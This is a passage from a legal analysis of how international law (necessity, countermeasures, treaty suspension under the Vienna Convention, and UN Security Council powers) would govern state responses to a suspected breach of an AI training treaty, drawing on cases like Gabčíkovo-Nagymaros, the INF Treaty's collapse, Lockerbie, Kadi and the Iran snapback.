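Wright also argued that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion need not always give prior notice, since notice could expose sensitive capabilities. This goes further than Article 52(2), which makes an exception for urgency but not for secrecy.

States disagree more openly about whether they may take countermeasures to help another state. In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that countries not directly injured by a cyber operation may take countermeasures to support the victim. France rejected such collective countermeasures the same year, and Canada said in 2022 that it did not yet see enough state practice to conclude that they are allowed.

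Under present law, a government probably does not have to publish its evidence before it takes a countermeasure. But the Netherlands pointed out in 2019 that a state may later have to account for its response in court and must then be able to produce evidence. A government that still refused to show how it knew about a training run could lose the case and owe compensation. It might also struggle to persuade its allies to join in, since each would be liable for its own measures if the secret intelligence was wrong.

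## Can a state break a treaty because of a danger it fears?

A countermeasure is lawful only if the other state has already violated an obligation. But the plea of necessity can excuse a state that breaks a promise to a country that has done nothing wrong, if that was the only way to escape a grave danger. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes necessity as a defense for breaching an obligation owed to a "less imperilled State".

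The plea could appeal to a government that fears another country's AI project but can't show that the project breaks any rule. The government would have to prove the danger rather than a violation. In the leading case, Hungary failed to prove the danger it feared.

### The conditions

The International Law Commission put the plea of necessity in Article 25 of its 2001 Articles. It wanted the plea to succeed only in exceptional cases, so it worded the article negatively: a state may not rely on necessity unless it meets every condition.

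The state must be protecting an essential interest, which need not be its own survival. The interest must face a grave and imminent peril, and breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect it, so the state has to use any lawful alternative, even one that costs more. The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community as a whole. A state also loses the plea if it contributed to the situation, although under the Commission's commentary minor contributions don't count. A treaty can also exclude the plea altogether.

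One of the Commission's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil left aboard. It offered no legal justification beyond the extreme danger, and no state protested. The facts fit the plea well because oil was already leaking towards the British coast, milder measures had failed, and Liberia lost little, since the ship was already a wreck.

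A successful plea excuses the breach only as long as the danger lasts. Article 27 leaves open whether the state must compensate the other side for its losses.

### A joint project on the Danube

The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). It concerned a treaty, signed in September 1977, in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest and to share the costs and electricity equally. The project was meant to generate electricity, improve navigation and prevent floods.

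A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would hold back the river and send most of its water into a canal on Czechoslovak territory, where it would drive a 720-megawatt power plant at Gabčíkovo. The plant would run mainly during peak demand, sending surges of water downstream. A second dam at Nagymaros, in Hungary, would even out the surges and generate another 158 megawatts.

Hungary and Czechoslovakia began work on the dams in 1978. Hungary asked to slow the work down in 1983, mostly for economic reasons, and in February 1989 the two countries agreed to speed it up again. By that spring, builders had completed 85 percent of the dam at Gabčíkovo and 90 percent of the one at Dunakiliti, but had barely started at Nagymaros. On May 13, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros. In July it also stopped preparing to close the river at Dunakiliti, and in October it abandoned the Nagymaros dam.

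Hungary said it had acted out of "ecological necessity". The plan would leave as little as 50 cubic metres of water a second in the old riverbed. Hungary predicted that the groundwater level would fall across the Szigetköz, the plain beside the river, and that the river's plants and animals would die out. It also feared for the wells downstream of Nagymaros that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's drinking water.

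Hungary's own scientists were less certain. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences concluded that building the system as planned posed an unacceptable risk. But it also said that it did not know enough about the consequences and could not be sure any harm would follow. It recommended further lengthy studies.

### Why Hungary's plea failed

The judges readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest (para. 53), but they were much harder to convince that it faced a grave and imminent peril in 1989.

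In paragraph 54 of its Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state has to establish that a peril exists at the time it acts, and that "mere apprehension" of a possible peril is not enough. The damage need not have happened yet, because a peril is a kind of risk. But the peril must be imminent, meaning immediate or near, which goes far beyond possible.

The judges added that a distant peril can count as imminent if the state establishes, when it acts, that the harm is certain and inevitable. By this reasoning, a dam that will definitely ruin a city's wells in thirty years is an imminent peril today.

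Hungary's evidence did not meet this test at either site. At Nagymaros, the feared damage from the reservoir lay far in the future and depended on how the Gabčíkovo plant would operate, on which the two governments had no final agreement. The danger to Budapest's wells was more pressing, because Hungary expected the river to wear away its bed below the dam. But dredging for building materials had deepened the bed there before 1980, so the project was not the only cause. At Gabčíkovo, Hungary feared slow natural processes whose effects were hard to predict. The Academy's committee had written that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were finished.

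Hungary also had other options. It could have regularly put gravel back into the river below Nagymaros, or treated river water for Budapest's drinking supply. These methods would have cost more, but the judges did not consider cost decisive. The Dunakiliti dam was on Hungarian soil, which gave Hungary some control over how much water reached the old riverbed, and the treaty let it take extra water in exchange for a smaller share of the electricity. The two governments were still negotiating. In October 1989 Czechoslovakia had offered to limit or give up peak operation and to delay Nagymaros by 15 months while Hungary studied the ecological risks.

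Finally, the Court held that Hungary had helped bring about the situation, so it could not have relied on necessity even if the emergency had been real. Hungary had joined the project after many scientific studies, and had asked to speed up the work only three months before stopping it. This part of the reasoning seems harsh, because a government that joins a project in good faith and later learns that it is dangerous might lose the plea because it joined. The Court acknowledged that Hungary was going through profound political change in 1989, which made consistent decisions harder.

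The Court ruled against Hungary by 14 votes to 1. Both sides had submitted extensive scientific evidence, but the judges never decided whose predictions were better. Hungary had accepted that it would owe compensation even if its plea succeeded.

### Czechoslovakia diverts the river

Hungary's decision left Czechoslovakia with an almost finished power plant but no water to run it. In November 1991, Czechoslovakia began building a substitute dam at Čunovo, upstream of Dunakiliti, where both banks were Czechoslovak. It started closing the river on October 23, 1992, and soon 80 to 90 percent of the Danube's water was flowing into the canal.

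Slovakia became independent in January 1993 and took over Czechoslovakia's side of the dispute. It argued that the new dam was the closest possible substitute for the joint project. The judges replied that Hungary had agreed to a diversion only as part of a system that both countries would run and benefit from.

As a fallback, Slovakia argued that the diversion was a countermeasure. The diversion met two of the conditions for one, since Hungary had acted unlawfully and Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work. But the International Court of Justice found the diversion disproportionate, because Czechoslovakia had taken sole control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water (para. 85). Hungary had not forfeited that share by breaking the treaty. The judges recognised that leaving the plant idle would have caused Czechoslovakia considerable financial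 losses, but still found the countermeasure unlawful. They did not rule on whether the diversion was reversible.

The judges found, by nine votes to six, that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build the new dam. Until October 1992 it could still have abandoned the works if the two governments had reached an agreement, and preparing a wrongful act is not the same as committing it (para. 79). This distinction could matter under an AI treaty, because a government that had gathered enough chips for a prohibited training run would not yet have carried one out. The treaty might, however, separately ban an undeclared cluster of chips.

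### Ending a treaty too early

On May 19, 1992, while the new dam was under construction, Hungary gave notice that it would terminate the 1977 treaty on May 25. It relied partly on Czechoslovakia's plan to divert the river, which it considered a material breach. The Court held that the notice was premature because the breach came only with the diversion in October (paras. 108–109). Hungary had good reason to expect the diversion, since Czechoslovakia had refused to suspend construction, but an expected breach did not justify termination. The Court added that Hungary had damaged its own right to terminate by breaking the treaty first.

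Hungary could not rely on necessity to end the treaty either, because the plea can only excuse a state for not performing its obligations, which revive once the danger has passed (para. 101). The judges also rejected Hungary's other arguments, among them that new environmental law, including the precautionary principle, prevented it from carrying out the project. They held by 11 votes to 4 that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty.

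A state that sees a violation coming may therefore neither terminate the treaty nor take countermeasures until the violation happens. An urgent court order could protect the state in the meantime, but only if a court has jurisdiction. On the day Czechoslovakia began to close the river, Hungary applied to the ICJ but acknowledged that there was no basis for jurisdiction. When the two sides agreed in 1993 to bring the dispute to the Court, they also agreed not to ask it for provisional measures.

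The judgment left both sides owing compensation, and the Court suggested that they cancel their claims against each other. It told them to run the remaining works jointly unless they agreed otherwise. The Gabčíkovo plant had been operating for almost five years by then. Hungary had no legal excuse for abandoning the Nagymaros dam, but it never had to build it, because both countries had given up on peak operation and the judges saw no point in the dam without it. Slovakia could keep the diversion if it gave Hungary an equal part in running the works and sharing the benefits. The Court was unwilling to order the two countries to undo everything that had happened since 1989, so each kept much of what it wanted despite having broken the law.

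### Can uncertain science ever be enough?

Hungary lost its case, but a state does not have to be certain of disaster to rely on necessity. In its commentary on Article 25, the International Law Commission accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

Suppose engineers find a widening crack in a dam above a town and estimate a one-in-three chance that it will collapse within a week. The collapse is uncertain, but the danger is well established and close. If instead nobody has inspected the dam and the engineers can't rule out a crack, the town only fears a danger. Hungary's situation was closer to the second case, because its scientists could not say how likely the damage was.

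The test is stricter for distant dangers, because the judges spoke of harm that is certain and inevitable. A one-in-three chance of disaster in twenty years would apparently fail the test, no matter how strong the evidence for that estimate.

One objection to requiring proof is that it may come too late. The Academy's committee wanted five years of measurements from Gabčíkovo after it was finished, so Hungary would have had to help complete the project to learn whether it should have stopped. The precautionary approach is meant to address this problem. In the bluefin tuna case, judges limited Japan's fishing even though they could not settle the scientific dispute.

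But in the tuna case a tribunal made that decision after hearing both sides, and it held the parties to quotas they had once accepted. A state that pleads necessity has already acted on its own judgment and broken a promise to a country that may have done nothing wrong. If a serious but unproven worry were enough, a government could escape many treaties by commissioning a pessimistic report. Hungary's case is a good argument for the strict rule, because Hungary had several ways to reduce the danger without abandoning the works.

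The rule is harder to defend when the possible harm is catastrophic and no lawful alternative exists, a combination the Court did not have to consider in 1997. A government that pleaded necessity over a rival's AI training run might be in this position. Surveys of worried experts would help its case about as little as the Academy's report helped Hungary's. Tests showing that a similar model had already behaved dangerously would be stronger evidence.

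### Necessity and the use of force

Necessity can probably never excuse force against another state. Under Article 26 of the Commission's Articles, a state cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states can't agree to set it aside. The Commission counts the ban on aggression among these norms. A government might argue that Article 26 does not apply to a single small strike because such a strike is not serious enough to be aggression.

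The Commission's broader answer to that argument is that it did not intend the plea of necessity for matters on which other rules already decide how far danger justifies an exception. It gives the use of force as a leading example. If states could bomb on grounds of necessity, the limits on self-defense would mean little, because a government could strike even if there had been no armed attack. The Commission regards the British raid on the *Caroline* as a case of necessity, but from a time when the law on force was quite different. Once fighting has begun, the laws of war exclude the plea except where they explicitly allow it, according to the ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes those laws.

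Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* does not show that necessity can justify attacking another country's territory, since the target was an abandoned ship. Bombing a foreign data center could kill people and would probably harm an essential interest of the host state, so it would also fail Article 25's conditions for pleading necessity. A government could more plausibly plead necessity for withholding AI chips that it had promised to supply. Even then, it would have to show that nothing milder, such as an inspection, could have dealt with the danger.

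## May a state suspend a treaty over a suspected breach?

A plea of necessity leaves the treaty in force. If the other side has broken the treaty, a state may be able to suspend it instead, which removes the obligation while the suspension lasts. Hungary cited a breach when it tried to end its treaty with Czechoslovakia, but it gave notice before the breach had happened.

Under Articles 60 and 65 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969, in force since 1980), a state may not suspend a treaty on suspicion alone. It can start the suspension procedure while it is still unsure whether there was a breach, but as with countermeasures, it is liable if it stops performing its treaty obligations and turns out to be wrong.

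### What counts as a material breach

Article 60 applies only to a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty without a legal basis or violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty".

The International Law Commission, which drafted these rules, rejected the term "fundamental" breach in favor of "material" breach. Its 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* explain that "fundamental" might cover only a treaty's central promises, while a supporting provision may have been just as important in persuading a state to join. Inspection rules are an example, so refusing an inspection could itself be a material breach.

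Oddly, the definition refers to the importance of the provision and not to the size of the violation. Read literally, it would make a training run 1 percent over the limit a material breach, because the limit is the treaty's main rule. Lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation is enough. The Commission agreed unanimously that only a serious breach should count, which favours the view that it is not.

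The Commission also worried about pretexts, because it found that states had often alleged a violation as cover for ending a treaty for quite different reasons. Article 60 therefore lets a state "invoke" a breach as a ground for suspension, which is a claim the other side can contest. A state may not simply allege a violation and declare the treaty over.

### Two parties or many

Who may respond depends on how many parties the treaty has and what kind of treaty it is.

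| Treaty | Who may respond | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties | The other party | End the treaty, or suspend all or part of it |
| Many parties | All the others, if unanimous | End or suspend it, either towards the violator or among everyone |
| Many parties | A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend it towards the violator only |
| Many parties, where one breach radically changes the position of all | Any party except the violator | Suspend its own obligations towards everyone |

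The last rule, Article 60(2)(c), exists because of a problem with disarmament treaties. Suppose five neighbours agree not to build missiles and one of them secretly does. If a second neighbour built missiles in response, it would also break its promise to the other three. Governments raised this problem in their comments on the draft, and the International Law Commission concluded that any party to such a treaty must be free to suspend it without the others' agreement.

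A ban on AI training would probably qualify too. But this freedom to suspend makes a mistake more dangerous. If one party misread the evidence, suspended the treaty towards everyone and started training, it would itself be in material breach, and every other party could then lawfully suspend too. The treaty could collapse even though nobody had violated it before the mistaken suspension.

### The procedure in Article 65

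A state that wants to suspend a treaty must first notify the other parties in writing, saying what it plans to do and why. It must then give them at least three months to reply, "except in cases of special urgency". If no party objects, it may suspend the treaty by sending the other parties a formal document. It can withdraw the notice at any time before the suspension takes effect.

If any party objects, the parties must look for a solution by the peaceful means listed in Article 33 of the UN Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. The accused state will probably object whether or not it is guilty, so most disputed cases will reach this stage. After twelve months without a solution, Article 66 lets any party to the dispute begin conciliation, but the conciliators' report is not binding.

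Some members of the Commission wanted the ICJ to have the final say, because they thought it dangerous to let states act on an alleged breach without a judge. Others thought governments would not accept giving the court that role. The Commission settled for notice and talks, and accepted that if these ended in deadlock, each government would have to assess the situation and act in good faith. So the accusing state may still end up judging its own case, though later than it would have without the procedure.

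In cases of special urgency, a state may wait less than three months, but it must still give notice and seek a settlement if another party objects. The Convention does not define special urgency or set a shorter minimum period, and the Commission's commentary gives no example. A government could reasonably argue that a training run due to finish in three weeks qualifies. But the accused state could object the same day, and the Convention is unclear on whether the accuser may suspend the treaty while they seek a settlement. For an obligation that the accuser owes only to the accused state, such as a promise to supply chips, an urgent countermeasure would have a stronger legal basis.

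No international court appears to have decided what makes a case specially urgent. It is also unclear how much of the procedure binds states that have not joined the Convention. In the Danube dams case, the International Court of Justice noted that both sides accepted that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflect customary law (para. 109). There is therefore a good case that the duty to give notice and discuss the matter in good faith is custom, but a weaker case for the exact three-month period. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it, so custom would govern these points in its treaties with China, including any on AI.

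### Greece and its neighbour's name

A case between Greece and North Macedonia shows what can happen when a state relies on breaches it cannot prove. After Yugoslavia broke up, one of its republics became independent as the Republic of Macedonia. Greece, which has a region of the same name, objected. In a 1995 interim agreement, Greece promised not to oppose its neighbour's membership of international organisations as long as it would be called "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia" in them. At NATO's Bucharest summit in April 2008, Greece opposed its neighbour's membership anyway because the name dispute was still unsettled. NATO did not invite the country to join, and the neighbour sued Greece that November.

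In *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011), the International Court of Justice found that Greece had broken its promise. Greece's three fallback defenses were that its objection could be a response to a material breach under Article 60, that it could be a countermeasure, and that a state need not perform its side of a bargain while the other side fails to perform a matching obligation. As Greece presented them, all three required it to prove that its neighbour had breached the agreement first and that the objection in Bucharest was a response (para. 123).

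Greece alleged that its neighbour had breached the agreement by negotiating in bad faith, using school textbooks that depicted a historic "greater Macedonia", tolerating billboards with an altered Greek flag, and renaming the airport in its capital. The Court quoted a 1925 arbitration between Chile and Peru that had required "clear and convincing evidence" of bad faith (para. 132). The evidence here suggested good faith instead, since the neighbour had been willing to put a compromise name to a referendum and Greece had rejected that name. The other complaints failed too. For example, the agreement did not ban renaming the airport. It only set out a procedure for raising concerns, which Greece had not properly used.

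Greece proved one breach, an army regiment's use in 2004 of a symbol that the agreement prohibited. The use stopped that year after Greece complained. The judges did not consider this a material breach, and found no evidence that Greece's objection four years later was a response to it. They also rejected the countermeasure defense, because the breach had already ended and the objection could not have been meant to stop it (paras. 160–165).

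Greece had given no advance notice of any suspension, and argued that a state answering an accusation does not need to. Article 65(5) gives some support for this, because it allows a state to give notice in its answer. The Court did not decide this point or whether the principle of non-performance exists in international law. *Separate opinion of Judge Simma* agrees that all three defenses failed and stresses that the Court found only one isolated violation.

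Greece's defenses also looked like afterthoughts, because it first told the Court that it was not seeking to suspend the agreement under Article 60 and later changed its position. A government that acts because of a suspected breach has a much better case if it says so at the time.

Greece faced few consequences for being wrong about the breach. The Court ruled against it by 15 votes to 1 but only declared that it had violated the agreement. Its neighbour joined NATO in 2020, after agreeing with Greece to rename itself North Macedonia.

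### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of breaking it with the 9M729 cruise missile. According to CSIS's *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations*, the United States put the missile's maximum range at 2,500 kilometres, and Western officials said in January 2019 that Russia had deployed nearly 100. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that Russia said the range was less than 310 miles (about 500 kilometres).

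Everyone agreed that the missile existed, but they disagreed about its range. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's launch tube to foreign military officers, but looking at the tube could not establish how far the missile could fly. Russia in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty with its missile-defense sites in Poland and Romania, its target missiles and its armed drones. An op-ed presenting the American case in The Moscow Times (2019) called these accusations false.

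According to the White House, the United States and Russia had argued about the 9M729 missile for nearly six years, in more than 30 meetings. *United States Initiates Withdrawal*, in the American Journal of International Law, describes what followed.

| Date | Step | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| December 4, 2018 | The United States declares a material breach and gives Russia 60 days to comply | Material breach |
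| February 2, 2019 | The United States suspends its obligations | Customary law on material breach |
| February 2, 2019 | The United States gives six months' notice of withdrawal | Article XV of the treaty |
| February 2, 2019 | Russia announces its own suspension | A "symmetrical" response, in Vladimir Putin's words |
| August 2, 2019 | The American withdrawal takes effect | Article XV of the treaty |

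No court or arbitrator ever ruled on the missile. Suspension for material breach is lawful only if the breach is real, but the United States could withdraw without proving how far the 9M729 flew. Article XV, quoted in *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), let a party leave "if it decides" that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Withdrawal required six months' notice, and suspension let the United States test banned missiles during those months, according to PISM's *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement*.

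The 60-day warning was shorter than the three months in Article 65, and after six years of talks, the United States would have had trouble calling the matter specially urgent. But Russia had known about the accusation for years, so another month would hardly have helped it prepare an answer. The episode is some evidence that states do not treat the three-month period as a strict customary rule, though one case cannot establish that.

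It also raises the Commission's worry about pretexts. Donald Trump announced on October 20, 2018, that the United States would leave the treaty. That was more than six weeks before it gave Russia the 60 days. His government also wanted to counter China, which had never joined the treaty and was free to build such missiles. But NATO's members all supported the finding of a material breach, and Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, blamed years of Russian violations, though she also called the treaty's collapse "really bad news" for Europe. The United States could have had both a genuine complaint and a separate reason to leave.

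### What suspension cannot do

Suspending the INF Treaty did not remove the 9M729. The Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Suspension Opens the Door to New Missile Pursuits* warned that the suspension freed the United States to speed up work on banned missiles, and Russia to deploy the 9M729 and develop new types without constraint. Leone's (2019) *U.S., Russia Withdraw From INF Treaty* reported that after the withdrawal both countries could deploy such missiles anywhere in the world. The United States tested one later in the month it withdrew. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

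Trump argued for suspension on the grounds that the United States could not be the only country bound by the treaty. This is a fair point, because a ban that only one side obeys does not stop the violation either, and it weakens the side that complies. The threat of losing the treaty may also deter cheating. But neither the 60-day warning nor the six months' notice persuaded Russia to give up the missile.

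The argument from fairness is weaker for a treaty that bans AI training because the training itself could endanger everyone. A country that answers a rival's missiles with its own may restore a balance, but answering a secret attempt to build superintelligence with a second attempt adds to the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. Article 60 allows a state to suspend part of a treaty rather than all of it, so the state could stop sharing data about its own chips and still obey the limit on training. That would avoid restarting the race, but the rival's training run would continue.

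## What must the Security Council know before it acts?

A state that suspends a treaty frees itself from an obligation, but it can't make the suspected violator stop. The UN Security Council can order a state to stop an activity, even a lawful one, without first proving that anyone broke the law. It can also require every other UN member to help enforce the order.

### Articles 39 to 42

The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter.

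| Article | What the Council may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | Recommend a response or decide on binding measures | It finds that there is a threat to the peace, or that a state has already broken the peace or committed aggression |
| 40 | Call on the parties to comply with provisional measures | Before it takes the steps in Article 39, to keep the situation from getting worse |
| 41 | Order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport or diplomatic ties | After a finding under Article 39 |
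| 42 | Use or authorise force | It considers that measures under Article 41 have failed or would be inadequate |

Article 25 requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council can move straight to force if it thinks sanctions would not work.

The provisional measures in Article 40 have the same purpose as the ICJ's interim orders, but the Council can call for them without a pending case, a plausible right or a risk of irreparable harm. The measures do not prejudge either side's claims. If a state ignores them, the Council must take that into account when it decides what to do next. Lawyers disagree about whether the measures are binding, because Article 40 says only that the Council may "call upon" the parties to comply.

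None of the four articles mentions evidence. A finding under Article 39 needs nine votes and no veto, and each government on the Council decides for itself what it finds convincing.

### A political judgment with legal limits

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was the first person to stand trial at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Council had created in 1993 under Chapter VII. He argued that the Council had no power to set up a criminal court, so the judges had to consider how much discretion the Council has.

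In the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), the appeals judges rejected Tadić's argument but held that the Council is bound by law. They considered a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression, which is easier to define legally. The Council has very wide discretion to decide that a threat exists, as long as it stays within the Charter's purposes and principles (para. 29). It has similar discretion in choosing its response.

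A threat to the peace does not have to be a violation of international law. The judges pointed out that the Council had often treated civil wars, including those in the Congo, Liberia and Somalia, as threats to the peace, even though international law does not generally forbid civil war. The Council could therefore decide that a huge AI training run threatened the peace even if no treaty prohibited it. It could also decide that a proven violation of an AI treaty was not serious enough to threaten the peace.

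The judges described provisional measures under Article 40 as a "holding operation", closer to emergency police action than to a court's work (para. 33). The Charter bars the UN from intervening in a state's domestic affairs, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII, and the judges did not think provisional measures fell within this exception. A government might use that reasoning to argue that computing inside its own borders is a domestic matter, but it could not use the argument against sanctions under Article 41.

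### Libya and the Lockerbie suspects

On December 21, 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. In November 1991, Scottish and American prosecutors charged two Libyans. Britain and the United States demanded that Libya surrender them for trial, accept responsibility for its officials' actions, and pay compensation. In resolution 731, adopted on January 21, 1992, the Council urged Libya to respond fully to these demands.

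Libya had a serious legal argument for refusing. The 1971 Montreal Convention, a treaty on attacks against aircraft, lets a state submit a suspect's case to its own prosecutors instead of extraditing them, and Libya said it was doing this. In March it sued both countries at the ICJ and asked for an order to stop them from coercing it into handing over the two men.

The ICJ finished its hearings on March 28. Three days later the Council adopted resolution 748 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. It found that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism through concrete actions, and in particular to respond fully to the demands in resolution 731, was a threat to the peace, but it did not find that Libya had bombed the plane. It ordered Libya to comply and imposed an air and arms embargo from April 15. The UN Security Council (1992) told states to apply the resolution despite any rights or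 duties under earlier treaties and contracts.

The International Court of Justice refused Libya's request for an interim order by 11 votes to 5 the day before the sanctions began, according to the Court's *The Court decides not to exercise its power to indicate provisional measures* (1992). Under Article 103 of the Charter, members' Charter duties prevail over their duties under other treaties. The judges considered that, at least at first sight, this rule applied to resolution 748. So even if Libya had been right about the Montreal Convention, an interim order could no longer protect its rights under that treaty.

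The American legal scholar Thomas Franck reads the order to mean that the ICJ tacitly assumed it may check whether the Council has exceeded its powers, and accepted that the Council had not. His reading is possible, but the Court stated neither point, and it did not finally decide the resolution's legal effect.

Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999 for trial by Scottish judges in the Netherlands. The judges convicted one man in 2001 and acquitted the other. The acquittal does not show that the Council was wrong to demand a trial, because the purpose of a trial is to test an accusation. The demand for compensation is harder to defend, because the Council assumed Libya's guilt before any court had heard the evidence.

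### Five minutes on Madrid

The Council made a plain mistake on March 11, 2004, after bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. Spain blamed ETA, an armed group seeking independence for the Basque region, and asked the Council to name it (U.S. Department of State, 2004). In a five-minute meeting that day, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1530, which condemned attacks "perpetrated by the terrorist group ETA" (United Nations, *Security Council Condemns Madrid Terrorist Bombings*, 2004).

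Investigators soon found that Islamist militants had carried out the attacks. *U.N. Loses Face Over Hurried Vote on Spain Bombing* (Deen, 2004) describes how little Council members had known. The American ambassador said after the vote that Spain had blamed ETA and that his government had no information to the contrary. Algeria's ambassador, who had also voted for the resolution, said it would be embarrassing if someone else turned out to be responsible.

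Spain had an election three days later, and its government had a political reason to want ETA to be the culprit because it had supported the unpopular war in Iraq. Spain told the Council that it had acted in good faith on its experts' analysis, but did not apologise. O’Donnell (2006), in *Naming and Shaming*, uses the episode to ask how easily a state can manipulate the Council and whether the Council should need evidence before it names a culprit.

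The mistake did little practical harm because the resolution imposed no sanctions, but the Charter would not have required more evidence for a resolution that did. The members relied on one government with an interest in the answer, and none of them had time to check. A government that brought the Council secret intelligence about a rival's data center would also be asking it to trust an interested party.

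The nine-vote requirement provides some protection. In 2003 the United States and Britain could not win enough support for a resolution backing war with Iraq, despite the American presentation about mobile weapons laboratories. Governments are likely to examine a claim more carefully when they are voting on a war than when they are expressing sympathy after an attack.

### Evidence against one man

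The Council also sanctions individuals, and some have challenged the evidence in national or European courts. In October 2001 a committee of the Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to Osama bin Laden. The United States, which had made its own finding against him five days before the listing, had requested it. The European Union then froze his assets, as the UN sanctions required.

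In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi. It held that European courts must review EU measures for compliance with fundamental rights, even if the measures carry out a Security Council resolution. The European Commission then sent Kadi a summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list, although it had no evidence beyond that summary.

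Kadi won again in July 2013, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the EU may not restrict him without evidence of involvement in terrorism (*The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment*, 2013). Under the judgment, available in full on the legal database BAILII, a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis" (para. 119). If the listed person challenges it, the authorities must show that their reasons are well founded, and the person does not have to prove innocence (para. 121). One well-supported reason is enough to uphold a listing, but the Court found none in Kadi's case.

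The judgment allows authorities to act on suspicion. One reason for listing Kadi was that terrorists might have met at a Bosnian bank, in which he was a major shareholder, to plan an attack. The court accepted that the authorities could state this as a possibility, but required them to support it once he disputed it. They produced no evidence.

The court also considered how much time had passed. In 1992 Kadi had hired a man who allegedly had links to bin Laden. The judges thought this might have been enough to list him in 2002 but held that it could not justify keeping him on the list after 2008 without further support (para. 156). This approach seems sensible because it lets authorities freeze money quickly on limited evidence but requires better evidence to keep it frozen.

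The UN removed Kadi from its list in 2012, according to FDD's *Europe’s Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013). By then he had spent more than a decade under sanctions that the EU could not support with evidence. The European judgments bind the EU but not the Council. The UN created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to review its counter-terrorism listings, but the European judges did not consider the UN's procedures an adequate substitute for a court. A sanctioned state has even less protection. The ICJ has said it has no general power of judicial review over UN bodies, though it may consider whether a resolution is valid if a case before it depends on the answer.

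### Iran's unanswered questions

The Council had better information about Iran's nuclear programme than about the Madrid bombings, because the IAEA had inspectors in Iran. In 2005 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by concealing nuclear work. But it was still unclear whether Iran had a weapons programme, and in early 2006 the IAEA could not rule out undeclared nuclear material or activities in the country. Its board reported the matter to the Council.

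On July 31, 2006, the Council adopted resolution 1696 under Article 40, by 14 votes to 1. It demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment by the end of August, and said it was acting to make mandatory a suspension the IAEA had already requested. The Council did not find that Iran was building a bomb, or even declare a threat to the peace. Enrichment does not in itself violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran insisted it had a right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes.

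Iran kept enriching, and in December the Council imposed sanctions under Article 41 in resolution 1737. More sanctions followed, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The Council still did not know whether Iran wanted a weapon, but it could respond to Iran's open refusal to suspend enrichment without resolving that question.

The Iran case is probably the closest precedent for a suspected AI training run. The Council could call for a pause and inspections while the facts remained in doubt, then impose sanctions if the host government refused. An inspectorate that could report what it had been unable to verify would help, as it did with Iran. Speed would be a problem, because nearly five months passed between resolution 1696 and the first sanctions, and a training run could finish in much less time.

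### How the snapback works

In 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in resolution 2231. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could veto any new sanctions resolution.

Paragraph 11 of resolution 2231 solved this problem by changing what the Council had to vote on. A participant in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another participant was guilty of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned automatically. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto", because a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution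 continuing the relief.

To trigger the snapback, a participant only has to state that it believes its complaint, and nobody has to confirm that the complaint is true. The rest of the Council can reject a complaint it considers baseless, but only if no permanent member vetoes the rejection. If Britain had triggered the snapback over a false report, for example, it could have used its own veto to ensure the sanctions returned.

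Who counts as a participant therefore matters. In 2020 the United States tried to use the mechanism two years after withdrawing from the deal, and almost all the other Council members refused to recognise its complaint.

### The dispute over its use in 2025

Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism on August 28, 2025, less than two months before resolution 2231 was due to expire. Iran had openly enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits, so they did not depend on disputed intelligence. Iran said it was entitled to reduce its commitments because the United States had withdrawn in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions.

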